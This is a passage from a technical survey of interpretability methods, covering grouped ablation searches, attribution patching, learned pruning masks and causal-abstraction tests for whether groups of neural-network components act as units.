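| Important heads | Each head separately | Blocks of the best size | Recursive halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 21 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 182 | 127 |
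| 64 | 1,024 | 512 | 639 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 726 | 1,023 |

Halving saves almost no runs once one head in eight matters. Testing heads in blocks works better when many of them matter, but the best block size depends on how many do, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand. The potential savings are largest for fine components. For example, halving could isolate a single important node among Chinchilla 70B's 2.7 billion neuron nodes in 65 runs.

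Halving discards groups, whereas SHAP's tree estimator for Owen values divides credit among them and conditional co-ablation keeps one known group whole throughout.

### Group screening and the need for known signs

Statisticians have used grouped tests since 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to screen military recruits for syphilis. One infected sample can't cancel another, so a negative result clears everyone in the pool, and only members of positive pools need separate tests. With 1% of people infected and pools of 11, this takes about 0.2 tests per person.

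In 1961, G. S. Watson extended the idea to experiments with many factors, the inputs an experimenter can vary. He assumed that factors don't interact, that every factor with an effect has the same positive effect, and that the experimenter knows the direction of each possible effect. He offered these strict assumptions only as a simple starting point.

Bettonvil and Kleijnen (1997) developed *sequential bifurcation*, which repeatedly splits groups of inputs to a simulation model. It can find the few important inputs among several hundred with relatively few runs. *Testing the assumptions of sequential bifurcation for factor screening* lists what this requires:

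- A second-order polynomial, which includes pairwise interactions, approximates the simulation well.
- The experimenter knows the sign of each input's separate effect.
- Inputs with no important separate effect have no important interactions, a condition called *heredity*.

If the experimenter knows whether each input raises or lowers the output, they can define the "high" setting of every input as the one that raises it. The separate effects in a group then all point the same way, so they don't cancel. An engineer may well know, for example, that higher demand raises costs.

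Researchers usually can't tell whether a language-model component, such as an attention head, helps or harms an answer until they ablate it. Measuring every component's sign this way would require the runs that grouping is meant to avoid. The sign can also depend on which other components are missing. For example, backup head 11.2 in GPT-2 small harms the IOI task only while the name movers are intact.

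Backup heads violate heredity because they interact strongly but have little effect separately. If two heads that fully back each other up start in the same group, ablating that group does damage, so the researcher splits it. Once the heads are in different halves, ablating either half alone does no damage, and the procedure discards both. A large effect that disappears when the group is split is evidence that the halves interact, so the researcher should record the group instead of dropping it.

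*Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* reports that strong heredity, the assumption that only factors with separate effects interact, fails quite often even in ordinary experiments. The paper therefore recommends including pairwise interactions from the earliest stage.

### A pair that the search misses

Suppose eight components don't interact. Ablating c1 does damage of +1, ablating c2 does −1 (an improvement), and ablating c7 does +0.3. The others have no effect. With a threshold of 0.2, recursive halving gives:

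| Group | Damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| c1 to c8 | 0.3 | Split |
| c1 to c4 | 0 | Discard |
| c5 to c8 | 0.3 | Split |
| c5 and c6 | 0 | Discard |
| c7 and c8 | 0.3 | Split |
| c7 | 0.3 | Record |
| c8 | 0 | Discard |

The researcher would conclude that only c7 matters and miss c1 and c2, which each have more than three times its effect. Without c7, the first test would have given 0 and ended the search. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the effects of c1 and c2 cancel exactly.

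The search would find both components if they were reordered so that c2 fell in the second half. In a large model, a random order puts any two given components in the same half slightly less than half the time. With five independent random orders, the chance that c1 and c2 share a half every time is about 3%.

Heads can't be reshuffled this way when they are grouped by layer. The separate effects of the six IOI heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small sum to −0.419, even though head 10.7 alone has an effect of −1.249. If the heads' effects added up, a search with a threshold of 0.5 would discard all six as a group.

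### Grouped search compared with gradients

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared grouped searches with a gradient-based method on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They looked for the neurons or parts of attention heads with the largest effects, counting each one separately at every token position. They tested three ways of patching many nodes at once:

- *Blocks* assigns nodes at random to groups of a fixed size and patches each group. It then tests nodes one at a time, starting with those in the groups with the largest effects.
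- *Hierarchical* places groups inside larger groups. It ranks each untested group by the smallest effect measured among the larger groups that contain it, and tests the highest-ranked one next.
- *Subsampling* patches many random sets of nodes. It scores each node by the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of those that don't.

All three assume that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects. However, Blocks and Hierarchical only postpone groups with small effects, so with enough runs they would test a pair like c1 and c2, though probably near the end.

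The gradient-based method, *attribution patching*, estimates a node's effect without patching it:

estimated effect = (activation on the other prompt − original activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation changes. If a node's activation consists of several numbers, the formula adds up the products. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every node, because the backward pass computes all the gradients together. The researcher then patches the nodes with the largest estimates to check those estimates.

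Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest effects. The grouped methods needed fewer passes than testing nodes in random order, but attribution patching needed considerably fewer than any of them. Confirming 100 nodes takes at least 100 passes with any method, so the methods differ in how many unimportant nodes the researcher tests along the way.

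Attribution patching's advantage over Blocks and Hierarchical grows with the number of prompt pairs, because those two methods must repeat their search for each pair, whereas attribution patching needs only a few passes per pair. Subsampling also works well with many pairs, because each random set can use a different pair.

Grouped search may still be useful for coarse components. Replacing a whole layer changes the activations more than replacing one neuron, so a straight-line estimate is more likely to fail. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching layers and windows directly. If that takes too many runs, they recommend Blocks for a single pair of prompts and Subsampling for many pairs. They did not test this advice, because their experiments covered only fine components.

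A researcher could also combine the two approaches. Attribution patching estimates signs as well as sizes, so its estimates could be used to group nodes with the same sign. This would partly replace the prior knowledge that sequential bifurcation requires, although wrong estimates would still allow some cancellation.

### Cancellation inside a single component

Attribution patching can have a cancellation problem even with a single component, because a component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of +1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about 0, and the researcher may never test the component.

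Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with *GradDrop*, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries much of the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one, so the node no longer appears unimportant. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. A second correction recalculates attention weights exactly, because the gradient can be nearly zero when a head already gives almost all its attention to one token.

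GradDrop doesn't solve the problem of c1 and c2. In the single-node case, the true effect is +1 but the estimate is wrong, so patching the node reveals the error. Patching c1 and c2 together correctly gives 0, so finding their individual effects requires patching them separately.

### Bounding what the search missed

Even with these corrections, attribution patching can miss important nodes. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues set aside the nodes with the highest estimated effects, 1,024 in their example, and apply Subsampling to the rest. For each remaining node, they test the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ. The smallest θ for which they can reject this hypothesis for every node, at a confidence level such as 99%, is an upper bound on the largest effect they missed.

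Random sets avoid the cancellation that hides c1 and c2 in a fixed group. On average, c2 appears equally often in sets with and without c1, so its effect drops out when the two kinds of set are compared. The same runs also give an estimate of every node's effect. If each set includes each node with probability ½ and the effects of the sets have a standard deviation of 0.5, each node's estimate has a standard error of 0.05 after 400 runs, however many nodes there are.

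The bound is less secure when nodes interact. If there are only pairwise interactions, the expected estimate for node i is

d(i) + p × sum of I(i,j) over all other nodes j

where p is the probability of including each node in a set. A dormant backup can therefore get a high score even though ablating it alone does nothing. Conversely, negative interactions can offset a real separate effect and make the bound too low. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each node then appears in fewer sets, so its estimate is noisier. The test also assumes that the sets' effects roughly follow a normal distribution.

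### Learning masks at several scales

More recent methods use training to learn which components to keep, instead of searching through groups in order. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, select attention blocks, MLP blocks, attention heads and neurons at the same time. Each unit has a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its activations on the original prompt and on a corrupted one. Training adjusts the masks to preserve the model's output and the correct answer, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible to 0. After training, each mask becomes 0 or 1, and switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

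For GPT-2 small, this adds 55,465 trainable numbers. The table shows what remained for three tasks: IOI, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and completing a later year:

| Task | Heads (of 144) | MLPs (of 12) | Hidden MLP neurons (of 36,864) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | 32 | 3 | 3,291 | 98.4% |
| Years | 9 | 6 | 3,366 | 99.2% |

The fine masks removed much of what the coarse masks kept, leaving only 53% of the hidden neurons in the six MLPs for IOI and 18% of those in the six MLPs for years. A circuit of whole MLPs can therefore include many neurons that the task doesn't need.

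Training took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory. Edge Pruning, which learns masks for the connections between heads and MLPs, took 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB. Edge Pruning kept all 12 MLPs on every task but matched the full model's output more closely, especially on IOI and pronouns. It also removed more connections on two of the three tasks, although Haider and colleagues counted their own method's connections conservatively by assuming all its remaining units were connected. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using several scales, because the methods also differ in what they are trained to remove.

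For IOI, the method switched off all attention in layers 8 and 11, which contain S-inhibition head 8.6 and backup heads 11.2 and 11.9. These heads may still be active in the full model, because the penalty favours keeping only one of two backups. The method finds a small set of components that can do the task, and it can leave out others that contribute. Haider and colleagues also note that the masks don't show which of the remaining components exchange information.

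The method also runs on larger models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it kept 58 of 512 heads and 12 of 16 MLPs for IOI. Five random starting points gave very similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed 91% of the heads but only 28% of the MLPs.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a single ranking of components instead of a separate mask for each circuit size. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, and mostly replaces the rest with corrupted activations. It then adjusts the scores to improve the output. The resulting circuits are nested, so the ten-component circuit is always contained in the twenty-component one. The method doesn't require a fixed group to show a large effect before considering the group's members.

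This method led a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The size of the lead is hard to interpret, because the score depends mostly on performance with large circuits and increases when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does.

### Whether coarse and fine circuits agree

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares searches for IOI circuits at two scales in Llama-3.2-1B. Using their software library, CircuitKIT, the researchers searched first among whole heads and MLPs, then among individual output channels of heads and hidden neurons of MLPs. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based method, and a variant that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and original activations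 (EAP-IG).

They kept about 70% of the units in every case, which left 371 of 528 heads and MLPs or 825,754 of 1,179,648 channels and neurons. A recovery of 1 matches the full model, and 0 matches its output on the corrupted prompt:

| Method | Units | Recovery, other units corrupted | Recovery, other units zeroed | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Heads and MLPs | 0.958 | 0.215 | 82 s |
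| EAP | Channels and neurons | 0.893 | −0.350 | 77 s |
| EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs | 1.000 | 0.346 | 140 s |
| EAP-IG | Channels and neurons | 1.000 | 0.241 | 147 s |

The finer search scored over 2,000 times as many units as the coarse one but took about as long, so starting with coarse groups saves little time when using gradients. The finer circuits were no more faithful, and the one from EAP favoured the wrong name when everything else was set to zero. These results don't necessarily contradict the advice that gradients work best for small components, because Kramár and colleagues measured how well gradients find individual effects, while Seth and colleagues tested large sets of units together, where interactions also matter.

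The scores don't show whether the two searches selected the same parts of the model, and Seth and colleagues don't report how much the coarse and fine circuits overlap. In another of their experiments, on IOI in GPT-2 small, contextual decomposition found a circuit with recoveries of 0.894 and 1.000 on the same two tests. Yet the circuit's 15 highest-ranked units included none of the 15 known IOI heads used for comparison.

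A direct check would be to count how many of each head's channels the fine search kept and compare those counts with the heads the coarse search kept. The comparison would need smaller circuits or a baseline for chance, since two random selections of 70% would share about 49% of all units.

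## Checking whether a group behaves as one unit

Setting a group to several different values, or changing only part of it, is a more informative check of whether it acts as a unit than ablating the whole group. Whole-group ablation can't show this. If each group is either on or off, a table of the damage for every combination predicts all whole-group ablations perfectly, because the table was built from them. All three partitions of the four invented components pass this test. Comparing coarse and fine circuits can show whether two searches agree, but not whether a group in either circuit acts as a unit.

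### The standard from causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple model of causes and effects correctly describes a more detailed system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a strict version called *constructive abstraction*. Each variable in the simplified model stands for one group of detailed variables, and the groups don't overlap. A translation rule determines the value of each simplified variable from the values of the variables in its group.

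The test compares two procedures. In the first, a researcher sets a group to some values, runs the detailed system, and translates the result. In the second, the researcher translates the values first, sets the corresponding variable in the simplified model, and runs that model. Both procedures must give the same result for every intervention on the simplified model, so the translation can't discard differences that affect the outcome. For example, a researcher shouldn't replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

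Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the simplified model records only each group's total vote. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting its total. Changing one person's vote has no clear counterpart in the simplified model, because the total also depends on the other 32 votes. Two 2026 papers, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, also match variables with whole groups.

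Another of their examples reduces an object's velocity, height and mass to its kinetic and potential energy. This works if a researcher sets all three quantities together, but fails if the researcher sets only the mass, because mass contributes to both energies. Similarly, a head in two overlapping groups contributes to both groups.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to neural networks. It tests a group with *interchange interventions*, its name for activation patching. One example is a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs either both match or both differ. Four neurons stand for "the first pair matches" and four others for "the second pair matches".

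Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Replacing the first four neurons' activations with those from an input whose first pair differs should change the answer to "true". With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations for replacing one group and 531,441 for replacing both from separate inputs. The network passed every test because Geiger and colleagues had designed it by hand to pass. In a network that learned the task through training, the matching groups were directions in a rotated hidden layer rather than sets of neurons.

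Real networks rarely match a simplified model exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions for which the network and the model give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score uses only the simplified model's output, not its variables or mechanisms. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a match on every variable.

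### Several values instead of on and off

Geiger and colleagues also describe a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three neurons:

- n1 = x1 − x2, or 0 if that is negative
- n2 = x2 − x1, or 0 if that is negative
- n3 = x1 + x2

The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values. For the numbers 7 and 3, the neurons hold 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7. Setting n1 and n2 to zero lowers the output to 5, which shows that the network uses the pair. It doesn't show what the pair represents, which could be which number is larger or the gap between the numbers.

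Giving the pair its values from other inputs separates the two interpretations. In the table, the network still receives 7 and 3:

| Source of n1 and n2 | Values | Network's output | Prediction if the pair means "which is larger" | Prediction if the pair means "the gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same input | 4 and 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The input 3 and 7 | 0 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| The input 1 and 9 | 0 and 8 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

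Geiger and colleagues choose the first interpretation and present the result as a constructive abstraction, but it doesn't meet their own definition because it fails in the second and third rows. The problem appears only under the interventions, since the output is right on every ordinary input. The gap gives correct predictions for any values of n1 and n2.

Replacing whole groups can still miss redundancy. Suppose two heads always carry the same positive number, and later layers use the larger of the two in one network and their average in another. Replacing both numbers with their values from a single other input has the same effect in both networks. Setting one of them to zero changes nothing in the first network but halves the number that later layers use in the second.

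Whether this last test counts depends on which settings of a group must have a translation. Beckers and Halpern require one for every setting. Geiger and colleagues allow some settings to have none, and their procedure for interchange interventions translates only activations that some input produces. No input makes the two copies differ, so a group of backups can pass as a single variable under that procedure.

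*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed random neurons from clusters in a trained network and tracked its loss and accuracy as they removed more. If the neurons in a cluster were complete backups for one another, removing them would do no damage until the last one was gone. If they worked independently and were equally important, the damage would increase steadily. If each were useless without the others, the first removal would do all the damage. For two clusters of four neurons, removing every member reduced accuracy only slightly, so accuracy couldn't show whether those neurons were redundant or irrelevant.

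### A test for opposing interactions between groups

The tests in the rest of this section follow from the definitions of damage and interaction. They are derivations, not published findings.

Suppose groups A and B have an interaction near zero. To find out whether opposing interactions cancel, a researcher can flip a coin for each member of A to place it in A1 or A2, do the same for B, and compute the contrast

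C = I(A1,B1) − I(A1,B2) − I(A2,B1) + I(A2,B2)

Let x be +1 for members of A1 and −1 for members of A2, and let y be +1 for members of B1 and −1 for members of B2. If there are only pairwise interactions, C is the sum of x(a) × y(b) × I(a,b) over every a in A and b in B. Squaring this gives the square of each interaction, plus products of different interactions. The coin flips make each product positive as often as negative, so the products average zero. Therefore

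average of C² = sum of I(a,b)² over every a in A and b in B

Squares can't cancel, so the average is zero only if no pair interacts. Bujanović and Kressner (2020) prove a general form of this identity in *Norm and trace estimation with random rank-one vectors* and use it to estimate the size of a matrix.

In the four-component example, {a1,a2} and {b1,b2} have an interaction of 0 because the +0.6 between a1 and b1 cancels the −0.6 between a2 and b2. There are 16 possible splits. The other 12 differ from these four only by exchanging the names of halves, which at most changes the sign of C:

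| A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | none | b1, b2 | none | 0 |
| a1, a2 | none | b1 | b2 | +1.2 |
| a1 | a2 | b1, b2 | none | +1.2 |
| a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | 0 |

Half the splits give 0, and the rest give +1.2 or −1.2. The mean of C² is 0.72, which equals 0.6² + 0.6². The coin flips must be independent, because if the researcher always put one member in each half, as in the last row, C would be 0 every time.

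The separate damages cancel in the formula for C, leaving

C = d(A1 and B1) − d(A1 and B2) − d(A2 and B1) + d(A2 and B2)

One split therefore takes four ablated runs per prompt, or eight if the researcher also wants the four separate interactions.

### Interpreting the contrast

If all the interactions between A and B had the same sign, no split could make C larger in size than I(A,B), because C adds some parts of that total and subtracts others. A single split with a larger C therefore proves that interactions of opposite sign exist, though a smaller C doesn't rule them out. This holds for interactions of any order.

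If components interact only in pairs, the average of C² also shows how evenly the interactions are spread across those pairs. If A and B form N pairs, the average is at least I(A,B)²/N, and it equals that minimum when every pair interacts equally. A much higher average means some pairs interact more strongly than others or in the opposite direction.

Measurements from the IOI circuit suggest that the test would work on real heads. When the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads were merged with the negative name movers, the group's pairwise interactions with the S-inhibition heads summed to −0.87, which squares to 0.76. The totals for the four classes imply that the squared pairwise interactions sum to at least 1.2, since numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. If higher-order terms are small, some splits must therefore give a C larger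 in size than the group interaction. A researcher could discover this without knowing the heads' roles.

One split isn't enough, however, because in the four-component example it misses the cancellation half the time. The chance that ten splits all miss it is 1 in 1,024. Measuring the size of the hidden interactions takes more splits. If components interact only in pairs, the relative standard error of the average C² over k splits is at most √(8/k), which is 89% for ten splits and 25% for 128.

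### Noise and higher-order interactions

On a fixed prompt with fixed replacement values, a network's output is essentially the same every time. Noise comes from using a limited sample of prompts or choosing replacement values at random. If the average contrast has a standard error of s, its square will overestimate the true squared contrast by s² on average. For example, if the contrast varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1. The average C² would then be 0.01 even if the true contrast were zero for every split.

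The researcher can correct this by measuring the contrast for the same split on two separate samples of prompts, then multiplying the two contrasts instead of squaring one. The errors in the two samples are independent, so they average out and leave the true square. A single product can be negative, but the average over many splits isn't inflated.

To include interactions that cancel across prompts, the researcher can square C for each prompt and then average.

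Higher-order interactions are harder to handle because a higher-order term enters C only if all its members in A fall in the same half of A and all its members in B fall in the same half of B. A third-order term therefore enters C in half of the splits, and a fourth-order term in a quarter.

Third-order interactions can offset pairwise ones. Suppose a1 and a2 each have an interaction of +1 with b, and the three together have a third-order interaction of −2. The group {a1,a2} then has an interaction of 0 with b, and C is 0 for every split.

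The eight-run version can reveal this problem. If there are no higher-order terms, the four interactions between halves add up to I(A,B). In this example, separating a1 from a2 gives a sum of 2, but I(A,B) is 0, so the third-order term is −2.

### Redundancy inside a group

The matching check within one group compares the damage from ablating the whole group with the damage from ablating each half:

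I(A1,A2) = d(A) − d(A1) − d(A2)

Separating a1 from a2 gives an interaction of 2 − 0 − 0 = +2, so they back each other up. Separating b1 from b2 gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so they contribute separately. If five heads can each do a job alone, every pairwise interaction is zero, but splitting the five into any two nonempty groups gives the full positive interaction.

Interactions inside a group can also cancel, so it helps to use several splits. Assigning each component to A1 or A2 by a coin flip separates each pair half the time. If all interactions are pairwise, twice the average of I(A1,A2) is then the sum of the interactions inside the group, and four times its variance across splits is the sum of their squares. For {a1,a2}, half the splits give +2 and half give 0, so the average and variance are both 1. This gives a sum of 2 and a sum of squares of 4, as expected for a single interaction of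 +2.

This check could provide the missing evidence about supernodes. Splitting ADAG's 13-neuron cluster once would take two further experimental conditions instead of 13.

Strong redundancy inside a group is a reason to keep its members together, while a large contrast between groups with little net interaction is a reason to split at least one of them.

### How many runs the checks take

Splitting each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers of heads in half gives 24 units, which form 276 pairs instead of 66. Twelve of these pairs join the two halves of the same layer, and the other 264 join halves of different layers. Measuring all the damages and pairwise interactions takes 301 runs per prompt, compared with 79 for whole layers.

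Computing the contrasts for every pair of layers takes 264 more runs for each additional random split. Forty splits would take 10,560 runs, slightly more than measuring every pair of heads directly. Testing only the pairs of groups on which a conclusion depends is more practical. For two layers, ten splits take 40 runs, while measuring all 144 pairs of heads between them takes 168. The difference is much larger for two groups of 100 features, which form 10,000 pairs but still need only 40 runs for ten splits.

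### Random groups and rival partitions

A large effect from ablating a group means little if ablating random groups of the same size does as much damage. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) clustered the neurons of image classifiers and divided each cluster by layer. They measured how much ablating each resulting group hurt performance, and compared this with the effect of ablating each of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

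A group with no special importance would rank above all 19 controls about once in 20 trials, so a top rank for one group is limited evidence. Hod and colleagues combined the ranks of all the clusters in a network. They found that clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, but their average importance was not always higher than that of random groups. This can happen when some clusters rank near the top and others rank low.

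They also varied the partition, clustering neurons by either their weights or the correlations between their activations, across the whole network or one layer at a time. For the smaller networks they normally used 16 clusters, and they got similar results when they repeated some experiments with 8 and 12.

Their measure is joint damage, so a cluster can score higher than random sets because its members are individually important. To test whether the cluster acts as a unit, a researcher could compare its internal interaction with that of random groups. Ideally, these groups would match the cluster's size, layer and total damage, as in the control for conditional co-ablation, because groups with larger effects may also have larger interactions.

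*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. The tests checked whether each circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while circuits discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Testing for unnecessary components by removing one at a time could wrongly count backup components as unnecessary.

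The average of C² also gives a way to compare partitions. If there are only pairwise interactions, the sum of their squares over the whole network is fixed, and a partition determines how much of it falls inside groups and how much between them. For the four invented components, the total is 4.72:

| Partition | Interaction between groups | Squared interactions between groups | Squared interactions inside groups |
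|---|---|---|---|
| {a1,a2} and {b1,b2} | 0 | 0.72 | 4 |
| {a1,b1} and {a2,b2} | +2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| {a1,b2} and {a2,b1} | +2 | 4.72 | 0 |

The first partition separates the network best, although its groups aren't independent. The second and third partitions have the same net interactions between groups, but their squared interactions differ. These comparisons require partitions with the same group sizes, because merging everything into one group would leave no interactions between groups.

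A group can stand for one variable even if it interacts strongly with another group. For example, two groups that carry out successive steps of an algorithm would interact strongly, and each would still pass the test from causal abstraction. So the squares measure how separate the groups are, while interchange interventions test what each group represents.

Researchers can also move only the members whose grouping is in doubt. For example, heads 9.0 and 9.7 are labelled as backup heads in the IOI classes, but they can't respond to the loss of the name movers. Recomputing the class interactions without them would show how much the results depend on that label.
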